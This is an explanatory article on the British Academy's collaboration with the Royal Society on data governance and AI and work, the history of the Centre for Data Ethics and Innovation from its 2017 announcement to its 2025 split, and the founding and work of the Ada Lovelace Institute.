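# The British Academy's relations with the Royal Society, the Ada Lovelace Institute and UK AI governance bodies

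## The partnership with the Royal Society, 2016 to 2018

The British Academy (the Academy) is the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences. It has held a Royal Charter since 1902 and is a registered charity. The Academy elects scholars to its Fellowship for distinction in subjects such as law, history, philosophy and economics. According to its *About us* page, it is funded by the UK government, major benefactors and individual donors, and awards more than £25 million a year to researchers. The Royal Society, founded in 1660, is the national academy of sciences. It is also a charity, funded by public grants and its own income. Both academies bring experts together, publish their conclusions and try to persuade ministers and officials, but neither makes or enforces rules.

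Between 2016 and 2018 the British Academy and the Royal Society worked together on data governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and practices that decide how organisations may collect, share and use data. In June 2017 their joint report, *Data management and use: Governance in the 21st century*, called for an independent body to oversee the whole system. The following year, the government and the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds social research, each set up a new organisation. The academies then reviewed the evidence on artificial intelligence (AI) and employment.

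Data was a natural subject for a joint project. A statistician can work out what a dataset reveals about a household, but lawyers and philosophers have to consider whether the household agreed to that and whether it matters. Genevra Richardson, a legal scholar and the Academy's vice-president for public policy, later described technological change as a challenge at least as much for society as for science in the British Academy's *Gauging the impact of artificial intelligence on work*.

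### How the academies made the 2017 report

Richardson chaired the project with Ottoline Leyser, a plant biologist who led the Royal Society's advisory group on science policy. The project began with a seminar on 26 July 2016. In *Connecting debates on the governance of data and its uses*, Leyser and Richardson (2016) describe participants from universities, government and business, with experts in ethics, law, finance, statistics and machine learning. The aim was to connect discussions that had been happening separately in each field.

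The British Academy and the Royal Society then issued a public call for evidence in September 2016, with replies due by 4 November. *Data Governance Call for Evidence* (2016) defined governance broadly, to include informal understandings and public engagement as well as law and formal organisations. The terms of reference also called for proposals for a "sustained and flexible platform" for debating data governance. The two bodies were therefore considering some kind of standing forum before any evidence arrived, although its form was still open.

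Eighteen organisations and individuals replied, according to the British Academy and Royal Society's *Submissions to our Call for Evidence*. They included the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, the UK Statistics Authority, Privacy International and the medical research charity Wellcome. The largest group came from health and medical research. The call had listed banking, retail, manufacturing and social media among the sectors of interest, but no company from those sectors appears among the respondents. The only industry representative was techUK, the trade association for technology companies.

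Some of the researchers who replied wanted easier access to data. The Academy of Medical Sciences complained that health researchers faced many sources of guidance but no single authoritative one. Ruth Gilbert, from a centre that links public records for research, wrote in January 2017 that her colleagues had been trying since November 2013 to connect hospital records in England with school results. The Department for Education had approved the link more than a year earlier, but NHS Digital, which held the hospital data, had not.

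Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of techUK, sat on the working group that considered this material. The group also had a review of the main regulations, a set of case studies and a review of public engagement, which the Royal Society and British Academy published alongside the report. Royal Society staff contributed to the engagement review, and replies to the call for evidence went to a Royal Society address. These details suggest that the Royal Society did a good part of the administration, but they do not show who shaped the ideas.

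### The argument for a stewardship body

The working group started from the view that data had changed faster than its governance. Organisations were collecting more data, of more kinds, and analysing it in ways that affected people and communities unexpectedly. Collection, management and use had also become hard to separate. The Royal Society's *New governance needed for data use in 21st century* (2017) explained that new uses made it difficult to define which data was sensitive. For example, a single electricity meter reading seems harmless, but analysing a month of readings could reveal sensitive information.

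The group found that the existing system already had much of what was needed, but that it had gaps and that different sectors worked in isolation. As a result, nobody was reliably drawing attention to cases where something that benefited many people put some of them at risk. The Royal Society's *AI and data governance from principles to practice* later described the problem as a series of "pervasive tensions and disconnects".

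Leyser and Richardson (2017), in *Data management and use*, proposed two responses, a set of principles and a new body. The overarching principle was that systems of data governance should promote human flourishing, so that data serves individuals and communities. Beneath it stood four more specific principles:

- protect the rights and interests of individuals and of groups;
- make trade-offs openly, accountably and with the people affected;
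- look for good practice, and learn from failures as well as successes;
- strengthen existing democratic governance.

A breast cancer study that the Academy of Medical Sciences had described in its evidence shows why the first two belong together, because asking the women for consent respected their individual interests but damaged a collective one. Researchers comparing the care of affluent and deprived women began by reviewing medical records without asking for consent, but a consent requirement came in during the study. When they repeated the analysis with only the women who had consented, they lost the important finding that more women from deprived areas had arrived with advanced tumours.

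The principle of human flourishing does not settle a conflict of this kind by itself, and people can interpret it very broadly. In a discussion of national security at a follow-up seminar on 16 October 2017, collecting data on suspects without their consent was described as a way to let the rest of society flourish. The British Academy and Royal Society's *Data management and use* seminar report records that view without endorsing it. The principle sets a general aim, but practical decisions depend mostly on the rules on openness and accountability beneath it.

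For that practical work the 2017 report set out three groups of functions, which the British Academy and Royal Society restated in 2018 in evidence to the government:

- anticipate, monitor and evaluate: consider alternative futures, manage risks, keep up with change and reflect on performance;
- build practices and set standards: develop sound ways of working and spread them quickly across sectors;
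- clarify, enforce and remedy: gather evidence, debate and decide, then act through permissions, incentives, penalties and redress.

### Smart meters as a test case

The smart electricity meter, one of the cases before the working group, illustrates these functions. Michael Veale, then a doctoral researcher at University College London, wrote the case studies for the British Academy and Royal Society's *Data management and use* project to stimulate discussion, and the academies did not present them as their own views.

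A smart meter measures a home's electricity use in real time and can transmit the readings. Detailed readings make bills accurate, help network companies plan capacity and allow suppliers to vary prices through the day. They can also show when people are at home and which appliances they use. Researchers have used electricity data to identify which television channel was being watched. The conflict between these benefits and privacy was partly financial. At European level, the operational savings did not cover the cost of installation, and the investment paid off only with flexible pricing, which needs detailed data. Flexible tariffs are likely to be cheaper, so poorer households may feel pushed to share more data.

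Anticipation would have meant asking, before installation, what anyone could infer from smart meter readings and how households would react. The Dutch government's first plans, from 2006, show the consequences of not asking these questions. They obliged households to accept meters that sent data every fifteen minutes and allowed remote disconnection. People who refused could be fined €17,000 or imprisoned for up to six months. A study for the Dutch consumers' association argued that the plan violated the right to private and family life, and the government's revised proposals let people refuse the meters. In Britain, Consumer Focus, a consumer group with statutory powers, did the monitoring and found that trials were already collecting half-hourly readings.

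Setting standards meant choosing among technical designs. One method encrypts each home's reading so that a computer can add up the encrypted numbers and decrypt only the total. A network company then learns a neighbourhood's demand without seeing any single home's. Britain instead routed the data through one licensed company, and the ministry in charge reportedly considered such privacy techniques immature. Germany chose a certified "gateway" device in the home, which sends encrypted data directly to the recipients the consumer authorises.

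Several authorities carried out the remaining functions. A working party of European data protection regulators clarified that the readings were personal data and so were covered by data protection law. In 2015 Ofgem, the British energy regulator, decided to extend the privacy rules for smart meters to similar meters already in homes, but then found that many of these could not apply customers' choices. It proposed requiring the companies that transmitted the readings to filter them according to each customer's consent.

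Existing bodies did much of this work, which somewhat weakens the case for a new one. The better argument is that a body responsible for data governance as a whole would look for gaps outside energy regulation, which an energy regulator has little reason to do. A smart thermostat, for example, may collect information about a household comparable to a smart meter's. General data protection law covers the thermostat, but the extra consent rules for smart meters do not.

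Participants at the October 2017 seminar saw similar gaps. They said that no organisation coordinated the various regulators and that data protection rules did not cover anonymised data. The participants pointed to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority as a model, because it had taken on a divisive subject early and steered the debate so that fertility treatment could progress.

The 2017 report proposed the stewardship body, an independent organisation that would oversee the system without regulating it. The body would check that somebody was carrying out every function, and would leave the ICO and other regulators in place. Future Intelligence, a technology news outlet, described it as an authority "with powers to act if needed". The academies described it more mildly, saying it would provide clarity and propose solutions where tensions arose. Others would remain responsible for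 enforcement, and the body's influence would depend on whether they listened. Walker's support for the body fits another of the academies' arguments, that a clear account of acceptable uses would give companies the confidence to try new technologies.

### The 2018 seminar on data ownership

The 2017 report had named ownership as one of the concepts under strain, because uncertainty about it could hinder trade in data and leave people unsure of their rights. On 3 October 2018 the academies and techUK held a seminar on data ownership. The Facebook and Cambridge Analytica scandal had broken that March, and many people were angry about what others had done with "their" data.

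The British Academy, Royal Society and techUK's *Data ownership, rights and controls* reports that participants concluded "data ownership" may be an unsuitable term, and that discussion should move to the rights and controls that individuals, groups and organisations have over data. It gives several reasons. Copying data usually leaves the original where it was, whereas stealing a bag deprives its owner of it. Much data also concerns several people. A person's genetic data, for example, is about their relatives too. And because the value often lies in a large collection, the company holding it looks more like a property owner than the people the data describes.

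Sarah Worthington, a specialist in property law and a Fellow of the Academy, argued in her keynote address that property protects people less than they assume. Under English law, the owner of a stolen bicycle who finds the thief is generally entitled to money and not to the bicycle. She said the distinctive strength of English property law is that it lets owners share assets through leases, loans and trusts. That requires an asset to share, and most legal systems do not treat information as one. Intellectual property is no exception, because what people trade are specific rights created by statute. Parliament could create similar rights for data, or restrict what data users may do, without calling anything property. She argued that the difficult part is deciding what the law should permit and forbid, and that this decision has to come first.

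Participants also saw problems with the alternatives to data ownership. Relying on consent burdens individuals heavily, because they cannot study the terms of every service they use. Data rights looked more promising, but existing human rights mostly belong to individuals and barely cover groups. Another option was to build institutions trustworthy enough that people would not need to manage every decision about data themselves. This is close to the stewardship that two of the three hosts had already recommended, so it offers little independent support for their view. Not everyone was ready to give up the idea of ownership. Irene Ng contributed a paper on a model that would give individuals intellectual property rights in their data. The published note represents the discussion, and none of the three organisations adopted it as policy.

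### The 2018 review of AI and work

Three weeks before the seminar, on 11 September 2018, the academies had published a review of what AI might do to employment. The economist Joseph Stiglitz gave a lecture to coincide with its publication, according to the Royal Society's *The impact of AI on work* (2018). The project built on the Royal Society's 2017 report on machine learning, so the Academy was again joining a programme that the Royal Society had already begun. The review nevertheless relies heavily on economics and the history of industrialisation, which are among the Academy's disciplines. The economic historian Nick Crafts, a Fellow of the Academy, was one of the four members of the steering group.

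The review collected existing research and produced no new data. According to the British Academy's *AI and work* page, it was published in two parts, a literature review by the consultancy Frontier Economics and a shorter synthesis by the academies. Frontier Economics gathered more than 160 English-language documents published since 2000 and examined 47 of them in detail. Two workshops and interviews with four specialists supplemented the reading, and outside experts reviewed the result.

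The Royal Society and British Academy's *The impact of artificial intelligence on work* reported an emerging consensus that 10% to 30% of UK jobs were highly automatable. Much of the variation between studies came from their methods. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assessed 702 occupations and placed 47% of US employment at high risk of automation. Later researchers objected that a machine may take over some of an occupation's tasks and leave others. A task-based study for the OECD put the share at 9% in the United States and 10% in the United Kingdom. The consultancy PwC, using more detailed data on tasks, reached 30% for the United Kingdom.

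The synthesis describes the 10% to 30% of jobs in its headline range as "highly automatable" in one passage, but in another it says they could face "some level" of automation over two decades, which is a much weaker claim. The academies warned that many of the forecasts rested on a few exercises in collecting expert opinion and might be most useful for prompting discussion. Jobs at risk would not necessarily be lost, because companies might adopt the technology slowly or move staff to new tasks, and cheaper products could raise demand for labour. In another study, PwC projected that AI would displace about a fifth of existing UK jobs over 20 years and create roughly as many.

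The evidence available in 2018 suggested that people with low pay and few qualifications were most likely to suffer from automation. PwC put the risk of automation at up to 46% for UK workers educated to GCSE level (the examinations taken at about 16) or below, and at around 12% for graduates. In a US analysis, 83% of jobs paying under $20 an hour were under pressure from automation, compared with 4% of those paying over $40. Care work and manual work in unpredictable settings, such as plumbing, appeared safer. Some researchers already thought the professions were more exposed than these figures suggested. Richard and Daniel Susskind argued that clients might value accurate legal advice more than a human adviser's empathy.

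The share of workers in occupations likely to shrink also varied by place, from 13% in Oxford and Cambridge to 29% in Mansfield, Sunderland and Wakefield, and people with less education were less likely to move for work. Industrialisation eventually made Britain richer, but according to the review, wages first stagnated for 80 years. The academies therefore did not expect work to end, but they expected the transition to cause some hardship and saw wider inequality as one of the greatest dangers, at least in the short term. Workshop participants suggested retraining, a broader curriculum after the age of 16 and changes to social security.

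Employment studies published in 2026 give mixed evidence on whether AI is costing young people jobs.

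## The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, from proposal to closure, 2016 to 2025

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was a government advisory body on the use of data and AI. The government announced it in November 2017 and split it up in January 2025. Five months before the announcement, a report by the British Academy and the Royal Society had called for a stewardship body, and both academies welcomed the announcement as a response to their recommendation. But MPs and the governing party had proposed similar bodies before the report came out.

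### Earlier proposals for a data ethics body

In 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended a "Council of Data Ethics" to deal with conflicts between privacy, anonymisation, security and public benefit. The government agreed to set one up, according to the committee's 2018 report on algorithms. The Royal Statistical Society and the innovation foundation Nesta had also made proposals in February 2016.

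That October, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) repeated the call and also asked for a standing Commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, to develop principles for AI and advise the government on regulation. The Royal Society (2016) responded on the day of publication by pointing to the review it had begun with the Academy. It hoped the results would help the government decide how to govern "technologies such as AI".

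Ministers accepted that offer. They formally replied on 16 January 2017 that the two academies were already working on the matter (UK Parliament, *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*). Three days later, in a statement from the British Academy (2017), Leyser and Richardson said they hoped their recommendations would inform "the best data governance framework". Ministers were therefore taking the project into account before it had recommended anything, although it also gave them a reason to wait.

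The Conservative Party's manifesto of May 2017 promised an expert Data Use and Ethics Commission to advise regulators and Parliament, before the academies had published their results. *A first look at the Manifestos*, by the privacy group medConfidential, quotes the pledge, and the Institute for Government (2017), a think tank, was already discussing it on 1 June. The academies' project was public by then, so it may have influenced the manifesto, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

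On 10 July 2017 Baroness Harding asked in the House of Lords when the government would set up the commission. Lord Ashton, a junior minister, replied that he could be more specific about timing only after the government had considered several reports, "particularly the Royal Society and British Academy report" (Hansard, 2017). He added that the government had not yet specified the commission's structure, function or remit. His answer is the clearest evidence that the 2017 report affected the government's plans, and it suggests the design was still open when the report arrived.

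The Chancellor announced the CDEI in the Budget of 22 November 2017. The UK government's *Building the new economy* called it a "world-first advisory body", and an industrial strategy published days later gave it £9 million. Theresa May, then prime minister, promoted the Centre at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 25 January 2018. She wanted it to work with international partners on the safe and ethical use of AI, and did not mention the academies (May 2018, *PM's speech at Davos 2018*).

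### Competing claims to the credit

Those closest to the 2017 report made careful claims about its influence. On Budget day, the Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement on Centre for Data Ethics* (2017) said the academies' recommendation had "in part led to" the announcement. The Academy's head of policy, Davis (2018), in *The importance of governance in today's data driven world*, called the Centre "in part a direct response" to the recommendation. The British Academy's *Response to Prime Minister's speech on national centre for ethical oversight* (2018) and the Royal Society's *Prime Minister speech on national centre for ethical oversight of AI* (2018) said only that the plans "reflect calls by" the two academies, which does not establish that the plans resulted from the recommendation. The Nuffield Foundation was not neutral either, because it had supported the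 recommendation and was planning a new institution with both academies.

Other organisations made claims of their own. Julian David, the chief executive of techUK, described the Centre as "our recommendation". His claim may partly overlap with the academies', since techUK's deputy chief executive had sat on their working group. Geoff Mulgan of Nesta pointed out that his organisation had published a road map for a similar institution two years earlier. The head of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said in a comment published by its sister centre, CSER, that his colleagues had long supported such a body.

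The government credited several sources with the idea for the Centre. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which was responsible for the Centre, consulted on its design in June 2018. DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018) traces the idea to the manifesto and "a number of wider calls" for a new body. A footnote identifies these calls as the academies' report, the Commons committee's 2016 report on big data and a paper by the Royal Statistical Society. It cites 24 pages of the academies' report and one page of each of the others. In an annex, DCMS thanks the organisations behind 14 reports and initiatives, including the academies' report.

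The academies' 2017 report probably had more effect on what the Centre was meant to do than on whether the government created one. DCMS proposed that the Centre should look ahead for gaps in the rules, promote good practice and tell ministers when they needed to act. These closely follow the report's three groups of functions, except that the academies had included enforcement among the tasks that somebody in the system must perform. DCMS also agreed with the academies that the new body should not regulate.

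### The complaint that the report neglected algorithms

The Commons committee was less impressed with the 2017 report, writing in May 2018 that the academies had "rehearsed important principles around data protection" but had not tackled algorithms more generally. This mattered to the committee because the government had cited the academies' work in reply to the committee's request for an AI commission. The committee was investigating whether algorithms make bias worse and whether people can understand and challenge algorithmic decisions about them.

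Leyser had already explained the academies' approach in a letter to a House of Lords committee on 29 November 2017 (Royal Society, 2017). She argued that governance should focus on the uses of data-driven technologies rather than the technologies themselves. On this view, the same software may need strict rules for sorting job applications but hardly any for recommending films. She also described data protection law as only a small part of the relevant law, and said that the energy, communications, competition and financial regulators also had a role.

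Her argument explains the omission but does not fully answer the complaint. Some problems, such as how to detect bias in an automated decision, arise in many uses, so it makes sense to study them together. The Royal Society had also presented the joint project in 2016 as help with governing AI. In the academies' defence, the Royal Society had published a separate report on machine learning in April 2017. DCMS came close to Leyser's position when it wrote in its consultation that applications often need governance and the technologies themselves do not.

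### The academies' advice on the design

The British Academy and the Royal Society responded jointly to the consultation. They supported most of the plan and focused on the public, openness and legal status.

The academies thought public dialogue deserved a more prominent place among the Centre's objectives. They said the Centre should find out what people know and think, and let people bring concerns to it directly. They warned that this would be expensive and that the Centre would need to work with organisations experienced in public dialogue. They also wanted it to involve community groups, which use data themselves and can hold local institutions to account.

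The academies agreed that the Centre should publish its reports when it delivered them to ministers. They expected disagreement, even conflict, and thought that arguing in public would help the Centre earn trust. They accepted that this openness might keep it out of some questions of national security or commercial confidentiality.

The academies also supported DCMS's plan to put the Centre on a statutory footing, with its existence and powers set by an Act of Parliament, but without any power to regulate, because they feared that organisations would be reluctant to talk to a regulator. To give the Centre's advice some force, Parliament might later require regulators to consult it and take account of its findings. The model was a rule in the Digital Economy Act 2017 that requires public bodies to consult the Office for National Statistics before they change how they collect data. The academies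 wanted to leave the details until the Centre had some experience, but noted that the prospect of statutory status would affect how others treated it from the start.

The academies also suggested that the Centre should mainly recommend action to others and carry out a task itself only if nobody else could. They wanted its first projects to build relationships, for example by working with insurers on the ethical use of AI or with consumer groups on data rights. They expected the Centre to deal with known or foreseeable problems, while the Ada Lovelace Institute looked further ahead. They found DCMS's proposed themes too focused on problems and wanted more attention to opportunities.

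DCMS received more than 100 responses and changed little. Its reply, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), accepted that the Centre should help shape public debate but ruled out large education campaigns, which the academies had not requested. DCMS promised to publish the Centre's reports, answer substantive recommendations within six months and lay an annual report before Parliament. Many respondents had asked for openness and a quick reply, so these commitments cannot be credited to the academies in particular.

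### The promise of a statutory footing

The CDEI never gained a statutory footing. In June 2018 DCMS intended to provide one "as soon as possible" and called it critical to the Centre's independence and authority. By November the department promised it at "the earliest appropriate opportunity", provided Parliament had time. The Centre's first chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs in February 2019 that there was little legislative time and that he hoped to address the matter early in 2020, as Research Professional News reported.

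Doubts about the Centre's purpose then added to the delay. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, wanted the government to clarify that purpose before it legislated. Its chair, Lord Evans, made this recommendation in *Lord Evans to PM Adviser on AI*, where he also supported having the CDEI advise regulators. In July 2020 an MP asked whether it was still government policy to make the Centre an independent statutory body. The minister, John Whittingdale (2020), replied in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* that the government was considering the Centre's future functions, which would inform decisions about its status. A consultation on the government's National Data Strategy also asked about the Centre's functions and status, according to Mondaq's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation publishes update blog post*.

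Whittingdale (2021), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, told Parliament on 10 September 2021 that the government was "not planning" to put the Centre on a statutory footing "at this time". An internal review had concluded that organisations needed more active support to innovate responsibly, and the Centre's "primary role" would now be "operationalising government's data and AI policy". The Centre would also no longer report to Parliament separately from DCMS, although the Commons committee had asked in 2018 for it to have a legal duty to report every year.

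This was the most important change in the CDEI's history. The academies had wanted a body that watched over the whole system and told others, including ministers, where it was failing. Whittingdale instead told the Centre to carry out ministers' policy. A government can reasonably want a unit to do that, but such a unit is poorly placed to point out the policy's faults.

### The end of the advisory board

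Whittingdale appointed a new advisory board in 2021. It met for the last time on 5 September 2023 and closed four days later. The news site The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that the government had made no public announcement. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and the interim chair, said nobody had discussed the decision with him beforehand. Another member had assumed the board would continue, but around August officials told the members that the board would close.

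The government disputed that it had dismissed anyone. In *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, his answer to a parliamentary question, Viscount Camrose (2023) said that the members' fixed terms ended that September and that the CDEI would draw on "a broader pool of expertise" from across its department. "Sacked" is therefore too strong a word, but the government could have renewed the terms or recruited successors, and it chose to do without a board. Marion Oswald, one of the departing members, referred to "the disbanding of the Advisory Board" in *Championing responsible innovation* (CDEI, 2023), a farewell post on the Centre's own blog.

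The change removed some outside scrutiny. Board members had gone through the standard public appointments process, and the board published minutes. After the change, officials could choose an expert for each project. Sir John Whittingdale came to the board's last meeting to thank its members. At that meeting, according to CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* (2023), members worried that other AI priorities in the department would crowd out the Centre's work. The government was then preparing for its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which focused on the long-term risks of the most advanced systems.

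### The new name and the split

On 6 February 2024 the government renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2024), said the new name better reflected its mission, and described the unit as a directorate that developed tools to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. By then it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had taken over AI policy from DCMS in 2023.

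When asked what the renaming had changed, the minister Ian Murray (2025) answered in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* that the remit "did not change", although the functions had evolved between 2018 and 2025. This is plausible, because the important change had come in 2021 and the new name mostly reflected it. The words "data" and "ethics" nevertheless disappeared from the title. In the same statement, Donelan announced that a new team would assess AI risks across all sectors, as part of a central function meant to keep regulation coherent and find gaps in it. This was close to what the academies had wanted from a stewardship body, but the government was building it elsewhere in the department.

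On 22 January 2025 the unit announced its own end. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) lists where the work and the staff went, all of them within DSIT:

- work on responsible AI, algorithmic transparency and privacy technologies in the public sector joined the Government Digital Service;
- work on AI assurance (checking that AI systems perform as they should) in the wider economy, and a prize for AI innovation, joined the AI Opportunities Unit;
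- the public attitudes team joined the Digital Inclusion team.

The unit said this would place specialists closer to the people adopting the technology. The projects continued, but the government no longer had a single team for the ethics of data and AI. Ministers could make the change without Parliament's approval because the unit had no statutory protection. In July 2026 the government abolished DSIT as well.

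### How the CDEI measured up

In 2017 the academies said that a stewardship body should be independent, deeply connected to diverse communities, expert across disciplines, closely tied to decisions, durable and visible, and nationally focused but globally relevant. The CDEI met some of these criteria better than others.

Expertise was the Centre's clearest strength while it had a board. The first members included the fertility specialist Robert Winston and Patricia Hodgson, a former head of the communications regulator Ofcom, according to IT Pro's *UK gov appoints first seats for Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*. CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* (2021) show that the later board included Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and the legal scholars Oswald and Mimi Zou. After 2023 the Centre still had expert staff, but no standing group of outsiders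 from different fields.

The Centre also did fairly well on **global relevance**. It ran a prize with the United States for privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data without exposing the individuals in it. It also arranged for its case studies on AI assurance to appear in an OECD catalogue. Board members, who were not neutral judges, praised the international response to this work and to the Centre's work on transparency.

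The CDEI had a mixed record on connection to communities. It worked with partners in local government, transport, recruitment and social care, and created a team to study public attitudes, which told officials what people thought. But the academies had also asked for a body where members of the public could bring a problem and expect a response.

The Centre's **connection to decisions** was close in some respects. The government commissioned its first two studies, on online targeting and on bias in algorithms, and in 2023 its staff led work on the official response to a Lords inquiry into large language models. Yet it struggled to change how departments behaved. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a common way to publish information about the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that affect people. A board member told The Record in 2023 that central government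 had not adopted the standard extensively and that ministers had failed to promote it in that year's white paper on AI. The standard had a real success only after the board had gone. In February 2024 the government decided to make it a requirement for all departments, according to Data Protection Report's *UK Government's response to AI White Paper consultation* (2024).

The CDEI lasted only a little over six years, under two names, and by 2023 it had worked under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. The unannounced closure of its board did not help its visibility.

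Above all, the CDEI lacked independence. In its early years it described itself as "working independently of the Government", but it was not a separate legal entity. DCMS funded it, civil servants staffed it, and its chair had to agree each year's programme with the secretary of state. The day after DCMS published these arrangements, a member of the House of Lords asked who such an independent body would be accountable to, according to Hansard's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018). The arrangements were initially supposed to be temporary. A former senior official told The Record that people had assumed the Centre would be put on a statutory footing or moved to arm's length from government. It ended up entirely inside a department instead.

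## The Ada Lovelace Institute, 2017 to 2026

The Ada Lovelace Institute is a research body that studies how data and AI affect people and society. The Nuffield Foundation set it up in 2018, while ministers were still designing the CDEI. The British Academy was one of its eight founding partners. The Institute is still running, nearly two years after the government split up the CDEI.

### The planned Convention on data ethics

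The Nuffield Foundation was planning a new body within weeks of the academies' 2017 report. Asked about a data ethics commission in the House of Lords on 10 July 2017, Lord Ashton said the Foundation would develop an "independent convention on data ethics" with the two academies, the Royal Statistical Society and the Alan Turing Institute. He said the government supported the idea and would contribute to it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data Ethics Commission* (2017).

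Tim Gardam, then the Foundation's chief executive, gave the fullest account of the plan at a techUK conference that December. In *Social well-being and data ethics*, Gardam (2017) noted that the ICO already dealt with privacy and consent, and that the planned CDEI would advise ministers, regulators and industry. He argued that these were arms of government and should not cover the whole field, and that a third body was needed where people from companies, universities and civil society could reflect and think ahead.

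The Convention would have had 12 to 15 members and a staff of about ten. Members would sit as individuals, not as delegates of their organisations, and lead working parties on particular problems. They would consider uses of data and AI that were lawful but could do widespread harm or good, unsettle norms such as consent, or lead to unpredictable developments.

One model was the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which the Foundation established in 1991 to examine ethical questions in biology and medicine. Gardam attributed the Council's influence to its independence and lack of formal powers, but saw limits to the comparison. A new medical technique usually comes out of institutions accustomed to ethical scrutiny and takes years to reach patients. Digital products can go from idea to public use almost at once, and far more people can launch them. A body that deliberates at the pace of a bioethics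 council therefore risks reporting after a product is in use.

The academies' influence is easier to see in this speech than in anything the government published about the CDEI. Gardam credited their report with much of the initial thinking, and he took the Convention's underlying aim, human flourishing, directly from it. Government lawyers had struggled with the phrase because it is difficult to frame in legislation, which he considered a good reason for a non-governmental body to keep it. But the launch announcement and the prospectus, both from 2018, instead refer to "well-being", the term in the Foundation's own charitable mission.

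### The launch and the partners

In March 2018 the Foundation launched the body as an institute, named it after the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace and committed £5 million over five years. The Nuffield Foundation listed eight "contributing partners":

- the British Academy
- the Royal Society
- the Royal Statistical Society
- the Alan Turing Institute
- the Nuffield Council on Bioethics
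- the Wellcome Trust
- techUK
- the governance programme of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor (later lists name Luminate, its successor)

The announcement traced the momentum behind the Institute to a manifesto by the Royal Statistical Society, the Commons committee's 2016 report on big data and, "most recently", the academies' 2017 report. The academies again shared the credit, although the Foundation had worked with them from the start.

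### What partnership meant for the Academy

Sources differ in how they describe the other organisations' role. In *Data science and the case for ethical responsibility*, a speech to the British Computer Society, Gardam (2019) called the Institute "a partnership" that the Foundation had established with them. The academies also described themselves as partners when they advised the government on the CDEI. Computer Weekly's *£5m Ada Lovelace Institute launched to look into data ethics* reported only that the Foundation had consulted them.

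The evidence suggests that the British Academy was consulted and took part in an early advisory group. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2018 prospectus, *Ensuring data and AI work for people and society*, executive chair Alan Wilson thanked nine colleagues from the partner organisations who had formed the initial advisory board. One was Genevra Richardson, who had co-chaired the 2017 report. Wilson did not say whom each member represented, but Richardson was the obvious link to the Academy. Julie Maxton, the executive director of the Royal Society, and Antony Walker of techUK were also members.

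There is no record that the Academy funded the Institute. The Institute's *Our funders* names the Nuffield Foundation as the main funder and lists additional funding from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, Luminate and the Health Foundation. It mentions the Academy only as a founding collaborator. There is also no record that the Academy had a reserved seat on the permanent board or a vote on the Institute's decisions.

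The Nuffield Foundation controls the Institute and appoints its chair, board members and director. It describes the Institute as semi-autonomous, with its own governing structure and terms of reference, but legally part of the Foundation. When the Foundation recruited the first permanent board, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Appointment of Board Members* (2018) told candidates that they would speak independently of their other affiliations. Under those terms, a board member who worked for the Academy would not have represented it. The board would set the strategy, approve the work plan and check that spending matched it.

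### Near-term and long-term work

The academies proposed how to divide work between the CDEI and the Convention before either had opened. In November 2017, Leyser wrote to a Lords committee for the Royal Society that the CDEI was well placed to take on near-term issues linked to government work and to advise on legislation, while the Convention could take a long view of fundamental questions as they emerged. In 2018 the British Academy and Royal Society added that the Institute could study the future consequences of data science, both direct and systemic. The Nuffield Foundation described the Convention as "upstream of government and regulation", meaning that it would examine questions before officials had to decide them.

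This made practical sense, because a team that advises ministers works to their timetable and has little time for questions they aren't asking. But the boundary was always going to be hard to keep. Facial recognition, for example, which Gardam discussed in 2019, raises both a lasting question about personal autonomy and an immediate one about which uses to allow. The Foundation had also never planned a purely long-term body. Gardam wanted the Convention to have a "bias towards impact", even at the risk of occasional failure, and thought that looking ahead should include changes already under way.

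The Institute has worked on much more immediate problems than the academies proposed. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it published *Exit through the App Store?*, a rapid review of the evidence. The review was meant to inform government and NHS decisions about using technology to help the country out of the crisis, according to the University of Southampton's *Professor Dame Wendy Hall appointed Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute* (2020).

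Two briefings from 2025 also dealt with decisions that officials were already making. *Learn fast and build things* drew lessons from more than 30 of the Institute's reports on how government uses AI and data, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *2025 Annual report and financial statements* (2026). Say reported in *Ada Lovelace Institute highlights issues for AI in public services* that these lessons, which the Institute did not present as comprehensive, had come up consistently in its case studies. *Licence to build* described public views on AI for policymakers. The Institute used both briefings to support its positions on transparency, evaluation, participatory design and oversight of private companies' involvement. The Foundation says that officials and committees then invited the Institute to present its findings.

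Much of this overlapped with the CDEI's earlier work on algorithmic transparency and public attitudes. That departed from the academies' plan, but the Institute still had a long-term view. It had followed public-sector AI for six years and could compare its early case studies with later ones, a continuity that the CDEI lacked.

Some of the current programme is closer to what the academies had in mind. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Strategy 2025-28* (2025) aims to establish what "AI in the public interest" could mean for different communities and where people would refuse to accept AI at all. The director, Gaia Marcus, declines in her introduction to plan around any single future. She writes that some people see AI as an existential threat and others see it as a clever novelty, and she expects each account to prove incomplete.

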